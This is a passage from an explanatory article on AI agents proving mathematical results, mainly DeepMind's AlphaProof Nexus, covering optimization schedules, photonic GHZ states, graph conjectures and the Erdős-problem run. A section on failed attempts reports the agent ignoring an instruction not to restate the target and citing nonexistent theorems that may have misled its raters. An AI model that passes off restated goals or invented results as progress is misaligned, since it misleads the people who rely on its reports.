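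A smaller *p* gives longer steps, which cover more time, but each step also pushes the point outward, as in the spiral. On *xy*, the push increases the squared distance by a fraction of about 1/*t*<sup>2*p*</sup>, up to a constant, and the pull reduces it by a fraction of about 1/*t*. If *p* is below 1/2, the push eventually exceeds the pull, and Ryu and colleagues saw the method diverge in simple tests. At exactly 1/2, the two are of the same order, and the outcome depends on the constants.

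The old settings can fail there. On the function 4*xy*, with *p* = 1/2 and γ = 2, each step adds a share of about 4/*t*, while the pull removes only about 2/*t*.

### The schedule the agent found

Tsoukalas and colleagues had marked the schedule, meaning the formulas for α<sub>*t*</sub> and β<sub>*t*</sub>, as an EVOLVE-VALUE, and the full-featured agent settled on

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{K\sqrt{t+\gamma}},\qquad \beta_t=\frac{\gamma}{t+\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 2.$$

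Tsoukalas and colleagues call this a novel parameter choice. It is close to the old schedule at the excluded value *p* = 1/2, but the step size is divided by *K*. On *Kxy*, the push is now a share of 1/(*t* + γ) whatever *K* is, and the pull removes about 2γ/(*t* + γ), at least four times as much.

Searching for the schedule and the proof together makes sense because a schedule is useful only if it satisfies the proof's inequalities, and at the borderline it does so only with suitable constants. Still, people had chosen the algorithm, and the shape of the schedule was mostly known.

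### The proof

The agent's proof does without the differential equation and works directly with the steps. It begins by showing that the point never wanders far. If *R* is the distance from the start to a solution *z*\*, then the squared distance from *z*<sub>*t*</sub> to *z*\* is always at most 12*R*². This follows by induction from

$$\|z_{t+1}-z^*\|^2\le\left(1-\beta_t+1.5\,\alpha_t^2K^2\right)\|z_t-z^*\|^2+\left(\beta_t+2\beta_t^2\right)R^2.$$

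For γ = 2, the first step turns a bound of 12*R*² into 0.75 × 12*R*² + 3*R*², which is 12*R*² again. Any smaller bound would increase at that step. The 12*R*² bound also implies that the point stays within a distance *D* = (√12 + 1)*R* of where it started.

Next, the proof shows that the point slows down. Let *d*<sub>*t*</sub> be the move from *z*<sub>*t*</sub> to *z*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. Subtracting one update from the next expresses each move in terms of the one before, the change in *G*, and a small leftover from the changing settings. Convexity and concavity guarantee that the change in *G* never points against the move that caused it. Because the update subtracts *G*, this can only help. Writing *s* for *t* + γ, the result is

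$$\|d_{t+1}\|\le\|d_t\|-\frac{1.15\,\|d_t\|}{s+1}+\frac{\gamma D}{s^2}.$$

The argument needs 1.15 to be larger than 1. If it were exactly 1, the leftovers would accumulate, and this inequality would only bound the moves by a multiple of (log *t*)/*t*. Surina and colleagues had suggested that the true rate might contain such a logarithm. The extra 0.15 removes the logarithm from the bound, so the length of the move is at most *E*/(*t* + γ) for some constant *E*.

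The last step is to solve the update for *G*:

$$G(z_t)=\frac{z_t-z_{t+1}}{\alpha_t}+\frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t}\,(z_0-z_t).$$

The move is at most *E*/(*t* + γ), and dividing it by α<sub>*t*</sub> multiplies it by *K*√(*t* + γ). The other term is at most *K*γ*D*/√(*t* + γ). Together they give

$$\|G(z_t)\|\le\frac{K(E+\gamma D)}{\sqrt{t+\gamma}},$$

and squaring both sides gives the theorem.

This is a page or two of standard inequalities, and the skill is in getting the constants to fit. The written version is incomplete at one step, where Surina and colleagues justify the 1.15 only for large *t* and refer readers to the Lean file for the rest.

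There is little sign that others had been working on the question. The directions for future work that Ryu and colleagues listed in 2019 did not include the case *p* = 1/2.

### The extension to constraints

One direction they did list was extending the result to problems with constraints, which Cai and Zheng (2026) had done by 15 April in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*. For example, *x* might be a player's chances of choosing rock, paper or scissors. These chances can't be negative and must add up to 1, but an ordinary step can break both rules. Cai and Zheng take the same anchored step with the same schedule, then move to the nearest permitted point. Their theorem also covers regularizers, which are extra terms that favor simple solutions and may have sharp corners.

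With constraints, *G* need not be zero at a solution. If you minimize *x*² for *x* between 1 and 2, the solution is *x* = 1, where the slope is 2. Cai and Zheng therefore measure only the part of *G* that the boundary doesn't cancel. They prove that the length of this part falls like 1/√*t*, which is equivalent to the earlier rate of 1/*t* for the squared length.

Their proof follows the agent's three steps. The new idea is to treat the correction back to the permitted region as one more term in the update, so that the old argument works with few changes. This idea comes from the two researchers' earlier work with Argyris Oikonomou. They also fill the gap in the prose version with a short calculation by hand, using 1.125 in place of 1.15. The two researchers, who already knew the field, read the AI's proof, repaired its presentation and built on it within a couple of weeks.

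### Faster methods already existed

Cai and Zheng say that 1/*t* is not the best possible rate. Another fix for the spiral is the extragradient method, which dates from 1976. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then uses those slopes to step from the original point. On *xy* with a step size of 0.1, the squared distance then shrinks by about 1% at each step instead of growing by 1%. For the general problem, the method's proven rate is 1/*t*, the same as for anchoring.

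In *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Yoon and Ryu (2021) combined the two by adding anchoring to the extragradient method, and proved a much better rate of 1/*t*². They also proved that no method of this general type can have a better rate. Their step size can stay constant, so the time covered grows in proportion to *t*, and the 1/τ² of the differential equation becomes 1/*t*².

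The combined method computes the slopes twice per step, but this barely affects the comparison. With 10,000 slope computations it can take 5,000 steps, which gives 1/5,000², or 0.00000004, compared with 0.0001 for the agent's bound (again without constants). A method from 2021 reaches 1/*t*² with only one computation per step by reusing the previous slopes for the trial step. Sohrabi and colleagues prove the same rate for a more flexible version, with a constant of 264 compared with about 35,000 in the agent's theorem.

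The agent's result therefore improved the guarantee for one particular algorithm, and anyone with exact slopes has had a faster one since 2021.

Surina and colleagues defend the simpler algorithm by arguing that it handles noise better. In machine learning the slopes are usually estimates from a random sample of the data, and the extragradient method can fail to converge with them. Ryu and colleagues had shown that anchoring still works with noisy slopes if the pull fades slightly more slowly, but they hadn't proved a convergence rate. The agent's theorem assumes exact slopes, so it doesn't give a rate for noisy ones. Sohrabi and colleagues have since proved a rate of 1/√*t* with noise for a closely related method that applies the pull first and then measures the slopes at the new point.

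## Work with mathematicians on graphs, additive combinatorics and quantum optics

In several other projects, as in Bérczi's algebraic geometry trial, people chose the questions and DeepMind's agent tried to prove the statements they wrote in Lean. Sometimes the decisive idea also came from outside the agent. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues listed three papers on this work as "in preparation". The quantum optics paper came out in November, but the papers on additive combinatorics and graph reconstruction don't seem to have appeared yet.

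### Green's problem 57

The Oxford mathematician Ben Green keeps a well-known list of 100 open problems. In October 2025 a volunteer named Rao offered to add them to Formal Conjectures (*Green's open problem list*, 2025). Problem 57 on the list belongs to additive combinatorics, which studies the patterns that come from adding things.

The question is about functions on a finite group, for example the numbers 0, 1 and 2 with addition that wraps around, so that 2 + 2 = 1. In this group there are nine ways to write a given *g* as *a* + *b* + *c*. Take three functions whose values have size at most 1, and let each of them depend on only two of the three numbers. Multiply their values for each of the nine ways and average the results:

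$$\phi(g)=\text{average of } p(a,b)\,q(b,c)\,r(a,c)\ \text{ over all } a+b+c=g.$$

Green uses Φ for the collection of all such functions φ and all mixtures of them. A second collection, Φ′, adds the restriction that *p* may depend only on the sum *a* + *b*, so it can't distinguish 0 + 2 from 1 + 1. Everything in Φ′ is also in Φ. Green asked whether the two collections are always the same, and guessed that they probably aren't.

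The agent first solved a version in which the functions take only real values. Green then told DeepMind that he had meant complex values, so the first version was a misreading, like those of the Erdős problems on density. Google DeepMind's documentation page for the problem in Formal Conjectures, *Ben Green's Open Problem 57*, now cites his clarification.

The agent could not immediately prove anything about the intended version. A numerical search then found a candidate counterexample on the group of three elements and a way to test it. The test multiplies φ(0), φ(1) and φ(2) by fixed numbers and adds the results to get a score. If some function in Φ scores higher than every function in Φ′, the collections differ.

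The search alone could not settle this because the values can be complex. If they were all real, the highest score in Φ′ would occur with every value equal to 1 or −1, and a computer could check all 2<sup>21</sup> cases on this group, about two million. Complex values can lie anywhere on a circle, so there are infinitely many cases, and a search with rounded numbers might have missed a higher score. DeepMind wrote a Lean theorem stating that the counterexample works, and the agent proved it, so the answer to Green's question is no.

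Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the agent "helped resolve" the problem, which is fair because the numerical search produced the counterexample and the agent supplied the proof. They don't say who ran the search.

### Photon experiments as coloured graphs

The quantum optics questions came from Mario Krenn, a physicist now at the University of Tübingen. He wanted to know which entangled states of light a laboratory can make with standard equipment. He focused on Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) states, in which *N* photons are in a superposition of all being in mode 0, all being in mode 1, and so on through *D* modes. A mode can be a path or a time slot, for example, but it is easier to think of it as a colour.

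The standard light sources emit photons in pairs. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) explains how Krenn and two colleagues represented experiments with these sources as graphs in 2017. Each detector is a vertex. Each edge is a source that can send one photon to each of two detectors, and the colours at its ends are the colours of those photons. The edge's weight is a complex number that gives the source's strength and phase.

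Experimenters keep only the events in which every detector receives exactly one photon. In the graph, such an event corresponds to a way of pairing all the vertices along edges. The weight of a pairing is the product of the weights of its edges. If several pairings give the same colours at the detectors, their weights add up and can cancel. For a GHZ state, the total must be 1 when all the detectors show the same colour, whichever colour it is, and 0 for every mixture of colours.

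Four detectors can be paired off in three ways, so three colours are easy:

| Pairing | Colour |
|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | Blue |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | Red |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | Green |

Krenn and his colleagues conjectured that four photons allow at most three colours, and that six or more allow at most two. If all weights are positive, nothing can cancel, and the mathematician Bogdanov proved the conjecture for that case in 2017. With complex weights, terms can cancel, and a proof has to rule out every way that cancellation could produce a counterexample. For four photons and four colours, this means showing that 256 equations in 96 unknowns have no solution. For ten photons and ten colours, there are ten billion equations in 4,500 unknowns.

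In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the agent had settled several conjectures of this kind, including those with four, six and ten photons and equally many colours. The November paper contains a general theorem that a GHZ state with at least as many colours as photons is impossible for every even number of photons from four up. Krenn and colleagues date this theorem to April. The agent proved the case with equally many colours and photons. The cases with more colours follow because deleting all edges of one colour from a working experiment leaves a working experiment with one colour fewer.

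### Why four photons can't have four colours

Suppose that a graph for four photons and four colours existed. Photon 1 always has a partner, which is photon 2, 3 or 4. For each partner and each colour that the partner can have, add up the weights over all colours of photon 1. This gives a table with three rows and four columns. Krenn and colleagues use these numbers as an example:

| Partner | Blue | Red | Green | Orange | Multipliers |
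|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, −1, 0 |
| Photon 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, −1 |
| Photon 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |

The multipliers in the last column make each row cancel. In the top row, for instance, 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

We multiply the total weight for each of the 256 colour combinations by the multipliers for the colours of photons 2, 3 and 4, then add the results. Each pairing contributes a product that includes the row total for photon 1's partner. Every row total is 0, so the sum is 0.

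For a GHZ state, however, only the four single-colour combinations have nonzero weight, and each has weight 1. Blue contributes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, and the other colours contribute 0 because at least one of their three multipliers is 0. The same sum would have to be both 0 and 6, so no such graph exists.

Suitable multipliers exist for any table of this shape. A row forces a colour's multiplier to be 0 only if that colour has the row's only nonzero entry. Three rows can therefore rule out at most three colours, which leaves at least one of the four to serve as blue. The choice of the other multipliers also matters, because if all three rows used 1, −1, 0, 0, red would contribute −1 and cancel blue. The same argument works for *N* photons, since there are *N* − 1 possible partners and at least *N* colours.

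It should fail for three colours, because the experiment above works with three, and it does. In that experiment, photon 2 is a partner only in blue, photon 3 only in red and photon 4 only in green, so the three rows rule out all three colours.

Physically, the multipliers describe measurements on the individual photons, chosen so that one combination of outcomes can never occur in the pair-source experiment but does occur for a true GHZ state. People worked out this interpretation from the Lean proof, which Krenn and colleagues, three of whom are at DeepMind, translated into ordinary mathematics.

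K. Mantey had already settled the case of four photons with computer algebra in 2023. For six or more photons, the agent's theorem gave the first upper limit on the number of colours that held without restrictions on the graph. It still left many cases open. With ten photons, for example, it ruled out ten colours but not three to nine.

In July, Kenta Kitamura used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to lower the limit to *N* − 2 colours for six or more photons. In September, Rishi Rajasekaran used the coding agents Codex and Claude to prove the entire conjecture, again in Lean. Krenn and colleagues write that the proof's core idea is related to their own, but that as far as they know, no human has yet understood the full proof.

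The conjecture concerns pair sources without extra helper photons. Krenn and colleagues ask what could be done with sources that emit three or more photons at once. *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (2026) took up that question the same month.

### A conjecture by a computer program

The agent also proved a conjectured inequality between properties of ordinary graphs, which have no colours or weights. Graffiti, a computer program that searches for plausible inequalities of this kind, generated the conjecture in 1996.

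A spanning tree of a connected graph keeps just enough edges to connect all the vertices without forming a loop. Its leaves are the vertices with only one remaining edge. Let *L* be the largest number of leaves that a spanning tree of the graph can have. For each vertex, find the largest group of its neighbours in which no two share an edge, and let ℓ be the average size of these groups over all vertices. The conjecture is that

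$$L\ \ge\ 2(\ell-1).$$

Take three houses, each connected to the same three utilities. Every vertex has three neighbours, no two of which share an edge, so ℓ is 3 and the conjecture promises four leaves. You can get four by keeping one edge between a house and a utility and attaching the other four vertices to its ends. Five leaves would need one vertex connected to all the others, and there isn't one, so the inequality is exact here. (Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the conjecture in their main text as if it used a maximum over the vertices, but the theorem in their supplement uses the average.)

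For each vertex, the proof places one token on every member of that vertex's chosen group. The average number of tokens per vertex is then ℓ, so it is enough to show that this average is at most *L*/2 + 1.

If two vertices *u* and *v* share an edge, no vertex gives a token to both, because a chosen group never contains two vertices that share an edge. Together, *u* and *v* therefore have at most as many tokens as there are vertices next to *u* or *v*. The edge between them forms a tree when all their other neighbours are attached as leaves. Extending this tree to a spanning tree never reduces the number of leaves, so *u* and *v* have at most *L* + 2 tokens between them, which gives the required average for two vertices.

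A vertex with more than the limit of *L*/2 + 1 tokens, which the proof calls heavy, therefore has only light neighbours, each below the limit by at least as much as the heavy vertex is above it. Many heavy vertices may share the same light neighbour, so the proof spreads each heavy vertex's excess over all its neighbours. A heavy vertex has more than *L*/2 + 1 neighbours, and a light vertex has fewer than *L*/2 + 1 heavy neighbours, so each light vertex receives less than it has room for and the average stays within the limit.

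The argument uses discharging, a standard technique in graph theory, and takes about a page and a half. It came 30 years after Graffiti proposed the conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that one AI system could eventually propose conjectures for another to prove.

### Rebuilding a graph from its cards

The graph reconstruction conjecture, due to Paul Kelly and Stanisław Ulam, is much more famous. Remove one vertex from a graph, along with its edges, and draw what is left on a card without labels. Do this for each vertex in turn. The conjecture is that the resulting deck of cards always determines the graph, as long as it has at least three vertices. (With two, each card shows a single dot whether or not there was an edge.)

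Here is a deck of four cards:

| Card | Edges on the card | Edges at the missing vertex |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 1 |
| Path through three vertices | 2 | 2 |
| Path through three vertices | 2 | 2 |
| One edge and a separate vertex | 1 | 3 |

The cards have eight edges in total. Each edge of the original graph appears on two of the four cards, because the other two each lack one of its ends, so the graph has four edges. Subtracting the number of edges on each card from four gives the last column. The vertex missing from the triangle card had one edge, and attaching it to any corner of the triangle gives the same graph, a triangle with a tail.

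For larger graphs, there are usually many ways to put a missing vertex back, and nobody knows whether the rest of the deck always determines the graph. The question is open even for bipartite graphs, whose vertices can be split into two groups with edges only between the groups.

DeepMind approached the bipartite case with AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve took about two days to find an algorithm that correctly rebuilt all 1,420 graphs in a test set. The researchers used these experiments to formulate two bipartite variants of the conjecture and propose an algorithm for full reconstruction. AlphaProof Nexus proved one of the variants.

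The cards in that variant contain more information, because they also show which side each vertex is on. The theorem also requires that the graph stay connected when you remove any one vertex and that no two vertices have the same type. A vertex's type consists of its degree (its number of edges) and the degrees of its neighbours.

The proof begins by counting edges, as in the example. It then finds the degrees of the missing vertex's neighbours, each of which has lost one edge on the card. Suppose that the graph has five vertices of degree 4 and none higher, that the missing vertex has degree 3, and that the card shows only three vertices of degree 4. Two of the neighbours must have had degree 4. They appear on the card with degree 3, so the proof subtracts them from the card's count of degree-3 vertices and repeats the calculation for degree 3, then for each lower degree.

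The same subtraction, applied to types instead of degrees, gives the types of the missing vertex's neighbours. This works because the graph is bipartite, so on the side opposite the missing vertex, only its neighbours change type. No two vertices share a type, so the types identify the neighbours and therefore every edge of the graph.

The assumption about types is very strong. It excludes every graph with any symmetry, since a symmetry moves some vertex to another of the same type. It also excludes every graph whose vertices all have the same degree, such as a cycle. The assumption makes the last step of the proof immediate. The condition on connectedness matters less, because the proof uses it only to ensure that every vertex has at least two neighbours. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the theorem "weak" reconstruction.

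The full reconstruction algorithm succeeded on all 1,420 graphs tested, which is encouraging, but the agent did not prove that the algorithm always works. It could still fail on a larger graph.

### Did the unfinished proofs help?

The agent produced only unfinished sketches for this larger statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the sketches still clarified the structure of the problem and led to simpler versions of the conjectures that had come out of the AlphaEvolve experiments. In their discussion, they say more generally that the agent's attempts, even failed ones, helped the mathematicians who worked with them understand problems better.

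They attribute this to the format. Lean has checked everything in a sketch except the marked gaps, so an expert can concentrate on those instead of rereading the whole argument. This is an advantage over a failed proof in prose, where the mistake could be anywhere. But Lean's check doesn't show whether the gaps are any easier than the original problem, or even whether the statements left in them are true.

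There is little evidence for the broader claim. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't name the mathematicians or say how many there were, and some of the people who used the agent also co-wrote the preprint. Reconstruction is their only concrete example, and they don't publish the sketches or the conjectures before and after the simplification. The planned paper on reconstruction could supply these details.

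## Why 344 of the 353 Erdős problems stayed unsolved

DeepMind ran the full-featured agent on all 353 open Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures in early February 2026. The agent worked on each one until it found a proof or reached 3,000 episodes. It settled 9 statements and failed on the other 344.

### What the 2.5% measures

Volunteers write the Lean statements, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the set of 353 problems depended on what they had formalized so far, not on mathematical interest. A question about primes, graphs or sums of sets, which Mathlib already defines, is easier to formalize than one that needs pages of new definitions. The set therefore favors questions that are easy to state in Lean.

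That doesn't make them easy to prove. The Erdős–Straus conjecture fits on one line: for every *n* greater than 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In August 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the most interesting and difficult open problems in his catalogue. Of the 65 problems on that list, 17 still had no version in Formal Conjectures, though Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the Lean statements that an AI then wrote for them as fairly simple.

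The 353 problems also include side questions. For problem 138, the agent answered one of these, while the main question went onto Bloom's list of hard problems.

So 2.5% is the share of one collection that one agent solved within one budget. The rate for Erdős problems in general could be higher or lower. Easy side questions, like the one for problem 138, raise the figure. Earlier attempts by other systems lower it, because some of the easiest problems had already been solved before AlphaProof Nexus started. Aletheia, DeepMind's agent for proofs in prose, had tried 700 open entries by January, and automatic provers regularly attempt the statements in Formal Conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents' searches vary a lot from run to run, so a second run on the same 353 statements might well have produced a slightly different set of solutions.

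### What the best failed attempts looked like

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the problems the agent had failed to solve. They found that the agent frequently left the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. On several problems, it also relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that turned out not to exist.

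In an invented example of the first fault, the target is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

```lean
lemma symmetric_primes (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ k ≤ n, Nat.Prime (n - k) ∧ Nat.Prime (n + k) := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk, hp, hq⟩ := symmetric_primes n hn
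  exact ⟨n - k, n + k, hp, hq, by omega⟩
```

The theorem's proof is complete except for one lemma, but this is not progress, because the lemma restates Goldbach's conjecture and is exactly as hard to prove. Two primes that add up to 2*n* always lie equally far from *n*, one on each side. For 16, the primes 5 and 11 are both 3 away from 8.

DeepMind had explicitly instructed the model not to restate the problem, but it did so anyway. The instruction is hard to follow because restating a problem is often the right approach. The agent solved problem 846 by turning a question about points into one about triangles in a network, then applying Ramsey's theorem. A restatement helps when the new version is easier, but a model that can't prove either version has no reliable way to check whether it is.

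The second fault might look like this, again with everything made up:

```lean
-- Kessler's theorem (1958), a standard result on primes
lemma kessler (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ k, k * k ≤ n ∧ Nat.Prime (n - k) ∧ Nat.Prime (n + k) := by
  sorry
```

There is no such theorem, and the lemma is false. For *n* = 8, *k* can only be 0, 1 or 2, which gives the pairs 8 and 8, 7 and 9, and 6 and 10. No pair consists of two primes. Lean still accepts the file, with a warning, because `sorry` can stand in for the proof of any statement, true or false.

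Invented citations may also have misled the raters, which were prompted to tolerate a gap in a standard step but not one that replaces the key insight. If a comment presents the key insight as a textbook result, a rater with limited knowledge of the literature could mistake the missing proof for a harmless gap. The raters may instead have detected the invented citations but still favored these sketches because the rest of the population was even worse, since the ratings only compare sketches with one another.

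A proof in prose can contain either fault and still read well. In Lean, the `sorry` remains in the file, so none of the 344 failures was mistakenly announced as a solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues make this point, which is a good argument for their method but doesn't explain the failures. An agent that has found no way to prove a theorem must leave the hard part unproved somewhere, and a lemma that restates the theorem is the obvious place.

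### Tao's complaints and a controlled test

In April, Terence Tao described AI's record on open problems as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom summarize four complaints he made at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. AI developers hide their failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used. It is unclear how much mathematicians steered the model, and often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

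DeepMind's Erdős run does well on the first of these, because anyone can compare the 9 solved problems with the 353 attempted. It does reasonably well on human help, since the agent worked alone from a Lean file, though people corrected the statements of problems 125 and 741 after its first answers. It does worst on the literature. The answer to problem 846 followed from a 2024 theorem, and a small change to a 1970 construction settles both parts of problem 12.

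Tao's complaints apply better to OpenAI's 1 August announcement of ten mathematical advances. OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Adamczewski and Bloom also complain that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. They designed FrontierMath Erdős to do that. Bloom chose the 65 problems he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 then open in his catalogue. He required that a human solution to each problem merit a paper in a high-level journal. He acknowledges that his taste influenced the selection, which includes seven problems about Sidon sets.

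The 65 problems became 68 Lean statements because one problem has two parts and the Hadwiger–Nelson problem has three possible answers, each with its own statement. That problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that any two points exactly 1 apart have different colors, and the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A model can prove either a statement or its negation. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with tools similar to those in Adamczewski's OEIS study and no internet access.

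GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. These don't count toward the score. The table covers every attempt, including the official one:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
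|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest in the catalogue. Erdős thought of it in 1931, at 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* positive integers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, and the first four are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have it, and their largest is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed multiple of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best known construction got the largest number down to about 0.22 times 2<sup>*n*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, however small, there is such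 a set whose largest number is below it.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 statements had solutions, according to the benchmark page of Adamczewski and Bloom's project. Many of these solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. This 25% is not comparable with the 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of help.

### Was it the model, the library, the budget or the problems?

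At least four things could have kept the 344 statements unsolved. Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have been good enough at mathematics. Mathlib may have lacked theorems that a proof needed. The search may have stopped too early, or the problems may have been very hard.

The evidence is clearest that the choice of model mattered. When DeepMind ran its basic agent with two smaller Gemini models, they solved none of the nine problems that the larger one had solved. FrontierMath Erdős reports a similar difference. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, for less than $300 each time, while the other four models failed on both. The repeated successes make it unlikely that the 2–0 difference was luck. All five models had the same statements, Mathlib and budget, so the difference must lie in the models.

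Some of the evidence about the budget comes from an accident. OpenAI hadn't published prices for GPT-6 Astra when Epoch AI ran the benchmark, so the software calculated its costs at an older model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, so an attempt that should have stopped at $300 ran to roughly $550. The extra spending produced one more solution, the $405 disproof of problem 1, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score. The other 65 attempts failed even at the higher budget.

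Repeating the attempts helped with problems 548 and 571. But Epoch AI also made two to five attempts on each of 56 problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved, 172 attempts in total. If AlphaProof Nexus behaves similarly, letting it run past 3,000 episodes would have solved a few more of the 344 problems and left most of them open. This is a guess, because the model, the agent and the problems all differ.

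The effect of gaps in Mathlib is harder to assess, but it can be decisive. An OpenAI model's proof refuting the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't have. Even with the right idea for a problem like this, an agent like AlphaProof Nexus would almost certainly have run out of episodes before finishing the Lean proof.

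All nine of the agent's Erdős proofs use elementary methods. This could mean that missing theorems blocked the other problems, or that the model can only find elementary proofs.

The failed sketches are a hint that gaps in Mathlib were not the main obstacle. If those gaps had been, the best sketches should often have depended on real theorems that nobody had yet written in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead report made-up theorems and restated targets. Aletheia, which wrote in prose and didn't need Mathlib, found new solutions to only 4 of its 700 problems. This is weak evidence, since Aletheia used a different model on a different set of problems, but it suggests that working without Lean would not have solved many of the 344.

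A proper test would give the same model the same 344 questions in prose, with the same computing power, and have experts grade the answers. Such a test would need many experts, and DeepMind has not reported one.

The remaining explanation is the difficulty of the problems, which can't really be separated from the ability of the model. The best independent measure of difficulty is how many good mathematicians have tried a problem and failed, but it poorly predicts what AI will find hard. Problem 74 was on Bloom's list of difficult questions, and Erdős and two colleagues had guessed the answer wrong, yet Adamczewski and Bloom describe GPT-6 Astra's solution as elementary. Many of the 344 are probably obscure questions that hardly anyone has worked on, and the agent failed on those too.

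### The stated limits, half a year later

In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that their agents' successes were concentrated in fields where Mathlib is mature and problems break down into manageable pieces, such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization. Most Erdős problems remained out of reach, they wrote, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory".

Both were fair descriptions of AlphaProof Nexus. As limits on AI they lasted only a few months.

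On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. About 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. The full solutions cover roughly 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen.

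42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. So by October a model could solve problems in prose faster than anyone was translating the solutions into Lean. A system that works only in Lean would have missed some of these solutions or found them later. Formalization had become a constraint for this newer model, whether or not it contributed to the failures in February.

One of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

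On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with the company's Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean and passes its checker.

This problem seemed at least as likely as any other to require extensive new theory. Tao attributed the earlier successes to AI's reliance on "very mature theories and textbooks", as quoted in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The October result partly fits that description. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. A problem that everyone expects to need a new theory may instead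 need an unexpected combination of old ones, and nobody can tell which until there is a proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict what DeepMind wrote about its own agents, because Alpöge is a specialist who worked with unreleased models, whereas AlphaProof Nexus received a Lean file and searched alone. But the remark by Tsoukalas and colleagues also implies that AI would solve most Erdős problems before the great theoretical ones. That order didn't hold, since 51 of the 68 statements on Bloom's list were still open three weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

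## What a proof cost, and how the simple agent compared with the full one

DeepMind's figure of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem is the cost of a successful search. It covers the language models' input and output during that search, priced at the rates Google charges its customers.

Those rates are per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the proofs, Moalla and colleagues list $2 per million tokens of new input, $12 per million tokens of output (including the model's reasoning) and $0.20 per million tokens of input that the system has recently read and kept in a cache. The cache matters because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. For example, a search with 40 million tokens of new input, 15 million of output and 200 million from the cache would cost $80 + $180 + $40 = $300.

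Tsoukalas and colleagues add up these amounts for the provers, and for the raters in agents that have them. They use the standard rates throughout, but Google charges 50 to 100% more for calls with over 200,000 tokens of input, so their figures are slightly too low if any prompts were that long. They report dollars because this shows what reproducing the work would cost, and because their agents use different mixtures of models. They say they don't intend the figures as a comparison with the cost of human mathematicians.

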